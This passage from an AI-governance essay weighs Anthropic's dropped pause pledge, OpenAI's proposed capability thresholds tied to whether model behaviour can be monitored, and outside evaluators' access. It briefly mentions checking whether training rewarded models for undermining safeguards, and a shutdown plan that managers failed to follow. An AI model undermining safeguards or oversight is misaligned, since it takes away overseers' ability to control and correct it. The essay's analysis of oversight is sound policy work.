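Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this condition is that a pause may not prevent any harm if a rival continues.

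That argument could reverse the decision about M. After the log, releasing M has an expected loss of 20 and a benefit of 10. If a rival were about to release an equally dangerous model, and M would add nothing to the total harm, the loss of 20 would occur anyway, and releasing M would be 10 better than withholding it. But a second dangerous model would usually add some harm, and the rival could use the same argument to justify its own release. A company also has an interest in believing that it has no lead.

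Even after dropping the pledge, Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said it made independently of any safety incident. A voluntary delay is welcome, but outsiders can't rely on it in advance as they could on a firm commitment. In September, thezvi suggested a more specific condition for Anthropic, most of which outsiders could have checked. Anthropic would release no new model at the Opus or Mythos level until about the end of the year unless a competitor caught up.

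OpenAI has complained that pausing alone puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, and on 30 November 2026 it proposed a shared rule. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building models beyond an agreed threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. If every leading company followed the rule, each would lose less ground to competitors by being cautious.

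The proposed measure of capability is a weak point. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing the threshold. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

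### Who may accept a risk to other people

The calculation for M counted the whole loss, but the developer might not bear most of it, because the victims of an intrusion need not be M's customers. If the developer bore a tenth of the loss, its own expected loss after the log would be 2 instead of 20. Releasing M would then be worth 8 to the developer, and investigating only 5. The developer could follow the expected-loss rule and release M, even though this would leave everyone together worse off.

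OpenAI decides on deployment internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI said that it requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, and that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This wording does not commit OpenAI to having the group review every determination.

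Barrett and colleagues' doubt about the shutdown plan concerns the same problem. They imagine evidence that managers had failed to follow the plan because they were under pressure to keep the system online, and they suggest having an independent authority oversee such decisions. The weakness is in the people who act on test results, so better tests of the model would not help.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November that give outside assessors somewhat more access. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess its models and safeguards, partly to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months. The team will examine claims, for example that training did not reward models for undermining safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports,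 but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors can make doubts harder to hide, but OpenAI still decides whether to accept them.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that whether to proceed with AI that improves itself without human involvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". In September, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the international standards the company proposes would not automatically require licences, reviews before release or official approval.

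Common standards for evidence would still help outsiders compare how much risk each company was accepting, but they would not settle who has the right to accept it. A developer can reasonably decide how much of its own money to risk, and informed customers can accept some risks to themselves. Decisions that risk harm to strangers should belong to someone who answers to the people at risk, such as a regulator. Where no regulator has that power, a developer could at least publish the serious doubts it intends to accept, early enough for people to object before it releases the model.
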